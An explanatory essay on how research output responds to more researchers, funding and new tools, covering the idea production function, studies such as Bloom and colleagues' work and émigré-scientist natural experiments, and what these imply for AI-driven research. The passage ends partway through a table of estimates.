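# How research output responds to new tools and more researchers, and what this implies for AI-driven research

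## What does it mean for research to respond to tools or to headcount?

How fast a research field advances depends on how many people work in it, how much money they have and what tools they use. Economists began to study this systematically in the 1960s, as Charles Jones recounts in *Growth and Ideas* (2004), and their findings bear on research budgets and theories of long-run economic growth. AI systems have since taken over part of researchers' work. Forecasters now also use the findings to estimate how much this could speed up science, or AI research itself, because the record of earlier tools and hiring is one of the few guides available.

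Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff, or keeps the same staff and buys an instrument that makes one step of the work ten times faster. How would each change affect its rate of discovery?

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and floor space can at least double its output by making the same goods twice over. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling a laboratory may not double its output. A second team that repeats the first team's experiment adds almost nothing, because everyone can use the same discovery. Extra staff help only to the extent that the work can be divided into different pieces and the results combined, and some work is hard to divide. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because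 they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

The instrument raises a different problem, which is that it speeds up only one step. If that step used to take half of everyone's time, a project that took 100 days now takes 55, because the other half of the work is as slow as before. The laboratory therefore finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast. The staff might do better if they found ways to use the faster step more and skip some of the slow ones.

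### Measuring output and effort

Nobody can count discoveries directly, so every study uses a proxy. Papers are easy to count, but a count gives minor and major results the same weight, and scientists can spread one finding over several papers. Citations show which papers other scientists used, but they take years to accumulate and also rise when a field grows. Studies of industrial innovation rely heavily on patents. *Beyond Patents*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, identified the 15 articles published in *Management Science* since 2010 that were most relevant to innovation, and 11 of them used patents. However, inventors leave many ideas unpatented, and a change in patent law can change the count even when research stays the same. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists the effect of patent law among many measurement problems.

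Measures of technical performance, such as transistors on a chip, bushels per acre, or the computing power a chess program needs to reach a given strength, come closer to what engineers want. But it is hard to match these improvements to the research behind them. Erdil and colleagues quote a team of economists who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they could not add together all the relevant work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

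The broadest measure is total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that its amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Statisticians infer it from a model, and their estimates can vary widely with the model and the data. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004, and another, based on a different series for national output, that it hardly grew at all.

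Whether research seems to be getting less productive can depend on how its output is measured. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses records on all US private-sector firms with employees. Research inputs had tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, which looks like a steep fall in what each researcher achieves. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only a subset of ideas, so their result does not settle whether discovery has become harder.

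Research effort, the input, is no easier to measure. A headcount treats a star scientist and a new assistant alike and leaves out equipment. Spending includes equipment but rises whenever salaries do. The usual compromise is to divide spending by a researcher's wage, which, as the OECD explains, gives the number of scientists the budget could employ if it all went on hiring them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) add in favor of this measure that if a field hires its best people first, the weaker ones hired later earn less and so count for less.

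Economists must also choose whose effort to count. For progress in chess programs, they could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group can grow far faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group makes each added person seem to have contributed less. Research productivity is then the field's growth rate divided by its research effort. In many fields, it has fallen for decades.

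### The idea production function

Most of the work on these questions uses one equation, the idea production function, in a form that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort and A is the level the field has reached, such as transistor density or crop yield. The left side is proportional growth, in per cent a year.

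The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of research progress with respect to the number of researchers working at the same time, meaning the percentage change in progress when that number rises by one per cent and other inputs stay fixed. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1, they make less than twice the progress because they partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark, try 3/4 as a check, and say there is no consensus on the right value. They also expect the short-run value to differ from the long-run one, since a field that doubles within a year will duplicate more work and hire more weak recruits than a field that doubles over decades. If so, a λ estimated from decades of gradual hiring would be too high for a sudden influx.

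The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the level rises. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. But earlier discoveries also equip later researchers, and β is the net result of the two effects. At β = 0 they cancel in percentage terms, so a constant staff can keep a field growing at a constant percentage rate forever. At β = 1 the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

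To see how the exponents interact, suppose λ = 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, β = 1, in a field that currently improves by 10 per cent a year. The field doubles its researchers once and then holds the number fixed. Its growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.5, about 1.4, to 14.1 per cent. But faster progress also means the field reaches harder problems sooner, and within three years growth is back at 10 per cent. Without the extra researchers, growth would have slowed to 7.7 per cent by then, so the doubling still raises growth, though by less each year.

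| Years after the doubling | Growth with original staff | Growth with doubled staff | Level reached, doubled ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 1.21 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.35 |

The growth rates converge, while the gap in levels widens towards a limit of about 1.4. A one-off increase in effort therefore leaves a field permanently ahead of where it would have been, but makes it grow faster only temporarily. Jones derives the same result for a whole economy. Moving a larger share of people into research raises the level of income, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth. Earlier growth models in effect assumed β = 0, so a single lasting increase in research staff permanently raised the growth rate.

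If research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, progress settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. r is also the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.31. At that value, productivity grows by 1.25 per cent a year if research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and doubling cumulative effort raises productivity by about 24 per cent.

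Those values come from Bloom and colleagues, who estimate β at 3.1 assuming λ = 1 and at 2.4 assuming λ = 0.75. The ratio λ/β barely changes, from 0.32 to 0.31. A long period of steady growth therefore determines r fairly well but leaves λ almost undetermined. This is a problem because what happens in the first years after a sudden increase in effort depends on λ.

The right-hand side of the equation is an example of the Cobb-Douglas form, in which inputs, each raised to a fixed exponent, are multiplied together. The same form can describe a tool that improves one part of the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, models a researcher's output as

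output = (code produced)^w × (other work produced)^(1−w)

where w is the share of working time that goes on coding. If coding fills half the time and a tool multiplies the code produced by ten, output rises by 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times. The laboratory with the new instrument gained only 1.8 times from the same tenfold improvement in half of its work. The gap comes from an assumption about substitution. In the Cobb-Douglas form a researcher can use plentiful code to make up for scarce work of other kinds, for instance by running a quick simulation where careful thought would once have had to do. The figure of 1.8 holds when every project needs its steps in fixed proportions. Real research probably lies somewhere between, and an estimate of how much a tool helps depends heavily on where.

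### More workers or faster workers

Raising S in the equation means adding parallel labour, with more researchers working at the same time at ordinary speed. In a serial speed-up, the same researchers do everything faster. λ discounts parallel labour, but a serial speed-up raises the rate of progress in proportion because it adds no newcomers to duplicate anyone's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that at λ = 0.75, a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year is equivalent to a speed-up of about 30 times. At λ = 0.5, it would be equivalent to a speed-up of 10 times.

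Human researchers rarely get a purely serial speed-up. A laboratory can hire more chemists, but hiring doesn't make each chemist think and read five times faster, or shorten the time a crystal takes to grow. A new instrument can provide a serial speed-up, but only for the step it accelerates.

AI can enter research by all of these routes. A program that writes code for a scientist is a tool. Benjamin Jones (2026) analyses AI this way in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research overall. An AI agent that carries out a whole project is more like an extra worker. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies, and can run each one faster than a person works.

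How a company divides its chips between copies and speed can greatly affect how fast its research progresses. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment in which ten high-end AI chips can run either one first-rate AI researcher at 50 times human speed or 50 such researchers at ordinary speed, each using a fifth of a chip. With λ = 0.5, the 50 ordinary-speed researchers make progress about 7 times as fast as one would alone. The single fast researcher makes progress 50 times as fast, if its experiments keep up, but they may not. Trammell notes that AI experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips does not shorten that wait.

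A copied AI also isn't quite the same as an additional person. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate, since new copies can start with identical knowledge and share their code and experiment logs without years of training. For now they also share their biases, so they are more likely to make the same mistake or pursue the same idea. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. These differences push λ in opposite directions, and there is little evidence yet on which effect is larger.

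Figures for "the AI speed-up" therefore mean little without knowing what has sped up. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the serial speed-up of engineering work at 1.6 times and the resulting speed-up of AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, and AI progress also depends on experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

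No field has yet run for long on mostly AI labour, so forecasters use past fields to set a prior, which is the probability they give to an outcome before considering evidence specific to the case. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute as one combined quantity of effort, so that historical data on people can stand in for missing data on AI. Such a prior should allow for a wide range of outcomes, since Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields no available measure of effort predicts progress detectably better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

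## What happened in fields where the number of researchers grew for decades?

From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. They kept this pace by expanding their research more than eighteenfold, so each researcher contributed a shrinking share of the yearly gain. Bloom and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy, and found it in nearly all of them.

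### How they measured it

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues track research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) over several decades. They define an "idea" as whatever raises output by a fixed percentage. They call this definition convenient and concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

They divide research spending by a wage, measured as the average income of men with at least four years of college. Adjusting only for inflation would be misleading because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. A laboratory with a constant staff would appear to be expanding, and its productivity would appear to fall even if its scientists discovered as much as before.

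"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" covers only fields where a good measure of output could be matched to the research behind it. Aircraft speed, solar panels and genome sequencing were considered but left out because the research input could not be measured. For chips, the paper adds up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Motorola and more than 25 other companies, and estimates how much of each company's budget went on chips from the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. For diseases, it counts scientific publications instead of spending, and compares them with the years of life saved by falling death rates.

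### What they found

The table gives their main results. The crop rows count only research on the seeds themselves, and the disease rows count only publications that report clinical trials. The last column is the difficulty exponent β, calculated with λ = 1. Bloom and colleagues do not report it for medicine, where its value would depend on the units they chose.

| Field and measure of output | Rise in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
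|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, total factor productivity, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Computer chips, transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, yield per acre, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| Soybeans, yield per acre, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.3% | 6.3 |
| Cotton, yield per acre, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| Wheat, yield per acre, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 6.1% | 6.8 |
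| New drugs, US approvals, 1970–2015 | 15-fold | 3.5% | – |
| All cancers, years of life saved, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer, years of life saved, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 10.1% | – |
| Heart disease, years of life saved, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 7.2% | – |
| Listed US firms, sales, over three decades | 4-fold | 11.1% | 1.1 |

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. When Bloom and colleagues include research on pesticides and herbicides, the fall in research productivity for corn shrinks to 6.2 per cent a year, and productivity for cotton rises by 1.3 per cent a year. Counting all cancer publications instead of trials reduces the yearly fall for cancer research from 5.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Productivity in cancer research also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, which suggests that a field can get easier before it gets harder.

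The chip estimate varies even more. Productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 347, depending on whose research is counted and how progress is measured, with the highest figure for Intel alone. A January 2017 draft put the rise in research needed for each doubling at 75-fold, and the authors cut this to 18-fold within the year.

Data on firms help check whether the hand-picked fields are typical. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 listed companies across three decades and compared their sales growth with their research budgets. Research productivity rose in about 12 per cent of these companies, stayed roughly constant in 4 per cent and fell in the rest. But sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and the fall in productivity is only 4.5 per cent a year when they use sales per worker instead. Their main sample also leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank, though the result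 holds when they relax that rule.

Research productivity for the economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2, and the rest comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Research productivity fell quickly for chips, even though their β is the lowest in the table, because β measures how much harder research gets with each doubling of output, and chips doubled far more often than anything else. At β = 0.2, chipmakers need only about 15 per cent more researchers after each doubling to maintain the same percentage growth. Over more than 20 doublings of transistor counts, those increases compounded into the eighteenfold rise in researchers. For the whole economy, each doubling of productivity requires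 nearly nine times as many researchers. For corn, it requires 23 or 147 times as many, depending on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because demand for better chips was growing fast enough to justify the falling return.

### What a doubling of effort would do to the economy

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, research effort that grows by 4.3 per cent a year sustains productivity growth of 4.3 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.4 per cent a year. The actual US average was about 1.5 per cent.

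If the country doubles its research effort overnight and effort then keeps growing at 4.3 per cent a year, productivity growth jumps from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent a year. After 16 years, growth has fallen to about 1.85 per cent, and productivity is 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth eventually returns to 1.4 per cent, while productivity approaches 2^(1/3.1) times the level it would otherwise have reached, a lead of about 25 per cent.

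That lead equals 16 years of ordinary growth, because effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year would have doubled in that time anyway. The extra researchers therefore bring the same advances forward by at most 16 years. In other fields, the same calculation gives an eventual lead that would range from 10 per cent higher corn yields to chips with 32 times as many transistors.

### Why progress got harder

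The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Another, which Benjamin Jones proposed in *The Burden of Knowledge* (2009), is that researchers must learn what others already know before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every decade. According to Bloom and colleagues, Jones found that inventors' age at first patent was rising and that research teams were growing.

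Growth in the number of papers may also slow a field's progress. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to ever become highly cited. Chu and Evans suggest that scientists with too much to read rely on well-known work. But citations measure attention, so this pattern does not prove that discovery itself has slowed.

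A growing research sector may also have to recruit people with less talent for research. According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show that average productivity falls temporarily as more workers choose research over production. If so, part of the historical decline comes from recruiting less talented researchers, and a β estimated from that decline is too high. Dividing spending by wages corrects for this only if weaker researchers earn correspondingly less.

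These explanations have different implications for a sudden influx of researchers. Problems get harder and training takes longer as a field advances, so those effects belong in β. Crowding and weaker recruits result from adding researchers, so they belong in λ and would appear as soon as a field expanded. Bloom and colleagues also mention causes that fit neither exponent, such as tighter regulation and established firms doing research mainly to defend their market position.

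### Objections to the finding

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on how an idea is defined. If an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If it adds a fixed number of transistors, chip research became about 64,000 times more productive. They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching definitions by counting years of life gained in the medical cases but percentage increases in the crop cases, even though life expectancy and crop yields had both risen roughly in a straight line.

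The chip result reverses depending on the unit used to measure output, but the crop result does not. If yields rise by the same number of bushels each year while seed research grows between 6-fold and 23-fold, each researcher adds fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues defend their choice of measures by arguing that their results depend only on whether output growth has a trend. Research effort rose so much that growth would have had to speed up enormously to match it. Their definition of "idea" is also the useful one for forecasting percentage growth, whether or not it matches the everyday meaning.

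Guzey and colleagues also doubt that narrow cases can reveal much about research in general. An economist studying vacuum tubes could have found diminishing returns just before the transistor replaced them. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that if new product lines made up for exhausted ones, research productivity would hold steady across the whole economy, but it has fallen. That answer relies on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues reject as a measure of innovation, so the dispute again depends on how well economists can measure output.

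Fort and colleagues challenge the finding with better data on US firms, which show patents per research dollar rising since 1977. Patents per research dollar did fall among listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, but these companies account for a shrinking share of US patents. Across the firms in the newer data, doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 20 per cent more patents in 1977 and about 39 per cent more in 2016 (elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). These estimates do not show that spending caused the extra patents, because a firm may raise its budget when it already has promising ideas.

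Fort and colleagues also find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened. The part of growth that patents do not explain fell, especially after 2002. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

These results are stronger evidence against a high β than against diminishing returns in general. In the model that Fort and colleagues test, new ideas per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as knowledge accumulates whenever β is below 1. If patents are a fair count of ideas, rising patents per dollar are therefore hard to reconcile with β = 3.1. They are compatible with β = 0.5, but even then a constant number of researchers would produce slower and slower percentage growth.

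More fundamentally, Fort and colleagues also object that economists can fit any combination of growth and effort if they can choose a new β for every field and period, so a good fit is not evidence that accumulated knowledge caused the slowdown. Bloom and colleagues think β naturally varies between fields, and they use this variation to explain why chips improved so much faster than most products. But the variation does not establish why progress became harder in each field.

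Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how a firm's productivity responds to its accumulated research. They found that the response had risen substantially, and that the return on an extra dollar of research had doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies would keep raising their research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for private firms. Bloom and colleagues argue that demand for chips made harder research worth paying for, and the same may be true of other products.

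However, a firm can earn a high return by taking sales from its rivals. Ando and colleagues believe this has become more common, and that new products now make competitors' research obsolete sooner. They cite Nokia, which stopped developing low-end smartphones after Apple and Google brought out better ones. So each company's research can be very profitable while the industry as a whole advances no faster. Their results are therefore compatible with falling research productivity across a whole field, which β is meant to capture.

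The disagreement also affects what AI researchers could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, points out that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, a vast supply of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If the main constraint is turning ideas into growth, more ideas may help much less.

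### Why a long trend cannot separate λ from β

In the idea production function, growth stays constant only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. That requires

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of output.

Economists observe only the two growth rates, which determine the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. For the US economy, much duplication with problems that get harder slowly (λ = 0.5, β = 1.55) fits the trend as well as no duplication with problems that get harder quickly (λ = 1, β = 3.1).

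For the same reason, the claim that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant does not depend on λ. Nor does the eventual 25 per cent lead from doubling effort. What does depend on λ is how soon the lead arrives:

| After effort doubles overnight | λ = 1, β = 3.1 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first year | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Lead after 10 years | 10% | 5% |
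| Eventual lead | 25% | 25% |

Erdil and colleagues applied several statistical methods to US productivity, computer chess and other software, and concluded that such methods cannot fully make up for poor measurement and uncertainty about the right model.

The ambiguity matters little for ordinary research budgets, because effort grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. If AI systems came to do much of the research, effort could grow far faster than in any field that Bloom and colleagues studied, and progress in the first years would depend heavily on λ. To estimate λ separately, economists need cases where the number of researchers changed too quickly for the field to become much harder in the meantime.

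## What happens when researchers arrive, leave or get more money suddenly?

A sudden jump in the number of researchers can reveal λ. If a field gains 20 per cent more researchers and advances 10 per cent faster before its problems get much harder, λ is ln 1.10 ÷ ln 1.20, or about 0.52.

The jump must also have a cause unrelated to the field's prospects, because funders tend to expand research that already looks promising. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Matt Clancy gives the example of Sputnik, which may have convinced US policymakers both that they were behind and that space research was likely to succeed. Comparing budgets with later progress would then attribute gains to the money that came partly from the field's better prospects.

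Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one input for some researchers but not others. They then use a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much output changed in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected group over the same years.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

Soviet mathematicians were almost cut off from the West for decades. The authorities inspected their foreign letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and 336 settled in the United States, according to Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The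 Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. From 1992 to 2008, those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans already there.

Borjas and Doran measured how closely the earlier work of some 29,000 American mathematicians matched the Soviet mix of fields, then compared how their output changed after 1992. Mathematicians whose fields matched perfectly (a correlation of 1) lost 0.13 papers a year relative to those whose fields were unrelated (a correlation of 0). Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American mathematician's output. But the average correlation among American thesis advisers was only 0.09, so the typical loss was far smaller.

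The Americans did learn from the newcomers. The share of their citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, and the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found a Soviet colleague who could help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But the number of jobs hardly grew. PhD-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Unemployment among new PhDs reached 12 per cent in 1991. Americans who worked in Soviet-style fields became more likely to change institutions or stop publishing, and the effect on moves was about twice as strong for those early in their careers.

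To find out whether American mathematics as a whole gained, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the Americans would have written without the influx:

| Papers per year | Expected from Americans | Actual, Americans | Actual, émigrés | Actual total minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 (± 371) |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 (± 326) |

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors. If the émigrés' papers had simply added to what Americans would have written anyway, the last column would show gains of 371 and 433. The data for the 1990s rule out a gain of 371, but the margin for the longer period includes both zero and 433. Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence of a large increase in total output, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no increase.

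The number of research posts stayed almost constant while some of the people in them changed, so this does not show that λ is near zero.

### German chemists in America

An earlier wave of refugees had a different effect. In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Of these, 93 lost their posts and 26 came to work in the United States.

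Moser and colleagues compared 60 patent categories in which at least one émigré held a US patent with 106 in which German chemists held patents but the émigrés did not. They counted patents by US inventors and left out the émigrés' own, so that any increase would reflect what Americans did differently.

After 1933, American inventors' patents rose from 149 to 287 a year per category in the émigré categories, but only from 218 to 249 in the comparison group. Adjusting for factors such as the age of each technology, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés increased patenting by 31 per cent. That estimate could be wrong if the émigrés ended up in unusual fields, and there is reason to think they did, because anti-Semitism kept them out of some of the most promising ones. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked"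 too Jewish. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, of 71 per cent, based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when exile was not yet a factor in their choice of field.

Both estimates assume that the two groups of categories would otherwise have grown in parallel. When Moser and colleagues account for each category's earlier trend, the overall effect remains significant, but many of the single-year estimates do not.

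Established American inventors did not benefit in chemistry either, and those who had worked mainly in the émigrés' fields became slightly less likely to patent. The growth came from newcomers. About 35 per cent more inventors entered the émigré fields each year, and three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Personal contact seems to have mattered as well. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré at some point together obtained 8 patents in these categories before 1933 and 568 afterwards. The overall effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after most of the émigrés arrived.

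Even so, 26 professors probably did not cause all of this. Moser and colleagues say the professors may have been the "tip of the iceberg" of a migration that also brought younger chemists, who worked in the same fields.

### Why the two cases differ

Neither influx made incumbents more productive, so the results differ on whether the field could grow. A patent office can grant any number of patents, and chemistry could absorb new inventors. Mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts and, as Moser and colleagues suggest, for limited space in journals. Americans also moved into the émigré chemists' fields, whereas American mathematicians moved out of the Soviet fields to avoid competition. The chemists' influence had more time to spread, because it was tracked until 1970, while the mathematics data end after 17 years.

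Calculating λ from the chemistry results would be circular. Moser and colleagues identify an entrant by that person's first patent in a category, so entrants and patents have to rise together, and people who joined these fields but invented nothing are not counted. The 35 per cent rise in entrants and 31 per cent rise in patents therefore can't be used to infer a λ of about 0.9.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

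German universities lost scientists to Nazi dismissals and later lost buildings to Allied bombing. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare how much scientists and facilities matter to research output. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientific talent reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varies. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. Only the dismissals had a lasting effect on output.

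The lasting damage came mostly from a fall in the quality of later hires, according to Moser and colleagues' account of Waldinger's related work. Doctoral students who lost their supervisors suffered, but professors who kept their jobs published about as much as before. This steady output bears on λ because, if professors had been getting in one another's way, those who stayed should have published more once their colleagues had gone. However, the loss of useful advice may have cancelled out any benefit from reduced competition.

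Close collaborators may be harder to replace than colleagues who only work nearby. Borjas and Doran cite research by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, who found that star scientists' co-authors became much less productive after the stars died.

Waldinger's comparison does not show that equipment matters little today. Losing a tenth of the staff is not necessarily as damaging as losing a tenth of the buildings, and modern research depends far more on expensive instruments. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less and that their output stayed lower. The two results are compatible if the damage depends on how hard the lost thing is to replace.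 A university can rebuild a lecture hall within a few years, but it may never replace a leading chemist or an instrument that a team spent a decade adapting to its experiments.

### Giving researchers more money

A sudden change in funding is a less direct test than a change in the number of researchers, because money has to be spent on staff, equipment or time before it can affect research. But funding has the advantage that rules sometimes distribute it almost at random.

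The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of research, is divided into 27 institutes and centres. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute must fund its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in quality. In some years, more of a research area's borderline applications happen to fall above the cutoff, so the area gets more money than expected. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used these windfalls to estimate how public research affects private companies.

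Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a study that followed each disease separately would have missed them. They also counted related patents that did not build directly on NIH-funded work. This broader count would show whether public money had merely replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves.

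Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used the same kind of cutoff in 2011 to study individual scientists, and the effect looked much smaller. Winning an NIH grant produced about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. The effect was probably small because many of the scientists who narrowly missed out found money elsewhere, so the study compared two groups that both had funding. The result is therefore a better guide to what one more grant does for one applicant than to what would happen if every funder doubled its budget at once.

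Some effects of money take much longer to appear. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of America's research effort during the Second World War. Places that had received more of its contracts were still patenting more in the same technologies in the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the wartime work created local clusters, which then attracted companies and inventors. As with the émigré chemists, much of the gain came from people who joined later.

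Clancy describes a study of federal research as a whole, in which Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 218 large changes in the research budgets of five US agencies. They used historical records to find out why each change happened and set aside those that responded to the state of the economy. A 1 per cent increase in the government's accumulated research was followed by a 0.2 per cent rise in national productivity, but only after 8 to 15 years. Dyèvre matched agencies to companies that patented in similar technologies and found that productivity rose by about 0.024 per cent after five years for each 1 per cent increase in annual government research. Neither figure is an estimate of λ, because both concern the level of productivity and λ concerns its growth rate. But they do show that a study covering only the first few years would miss most of the benefit.

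More money also does not always buy more research. Austan Goolsbee pointed out in 1998 that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the supply of scientists cannot expand quickly. When the US government spent more on research, a significant part of the increase went into higher pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers during defence build-ups. He calculated that standard estimates of the benefits of research funding were 30 to 50 per cent too high because they ignored this.

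For λ, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose that spending doubles, researchers' pay rises by 30 per cent and progress speeds up by 35 per cent. Measured against spending, λ appears to be 0.43. But the money bought only 54 per cent more research time, and measured against that, λ is 0.70. Dividing spending by the average graduate wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, would not fully correct for this, because physicists' pay can rise much faster than the average graduate's.

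### Statistical estimates of λ

Economists have also estimated λ directly, usually by regressing patent counts on research spending or the number of researchers. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled such estimates from many studies in a meta-regression, which tests whether differences in data or method explain why the estimates disagree. Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as fairly strong diminishing returns to adding inputs, meaning λ is well below 1.

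*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists the results of earlier studies without pooling them. The oldest, by Pakes and Griliches, Hall and colleagues, and Kortum, estimate how patenting in the United States responds to research. Porter and Stern compare OECD countries, Gong and colleagues use data for the United States and Germany, and Abdih and Joutz use international data. Besiroglu and colleagues use γ for the exponent on researchers, which is λ here, and θ for the effect of existing knowledge on the number of new ideas, so β = 1 − θ.

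| Study | Year | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches | 1984 | 0.56 | – |
| Hall and colleagues | 1988 | 0.16 to 0.34 | – |
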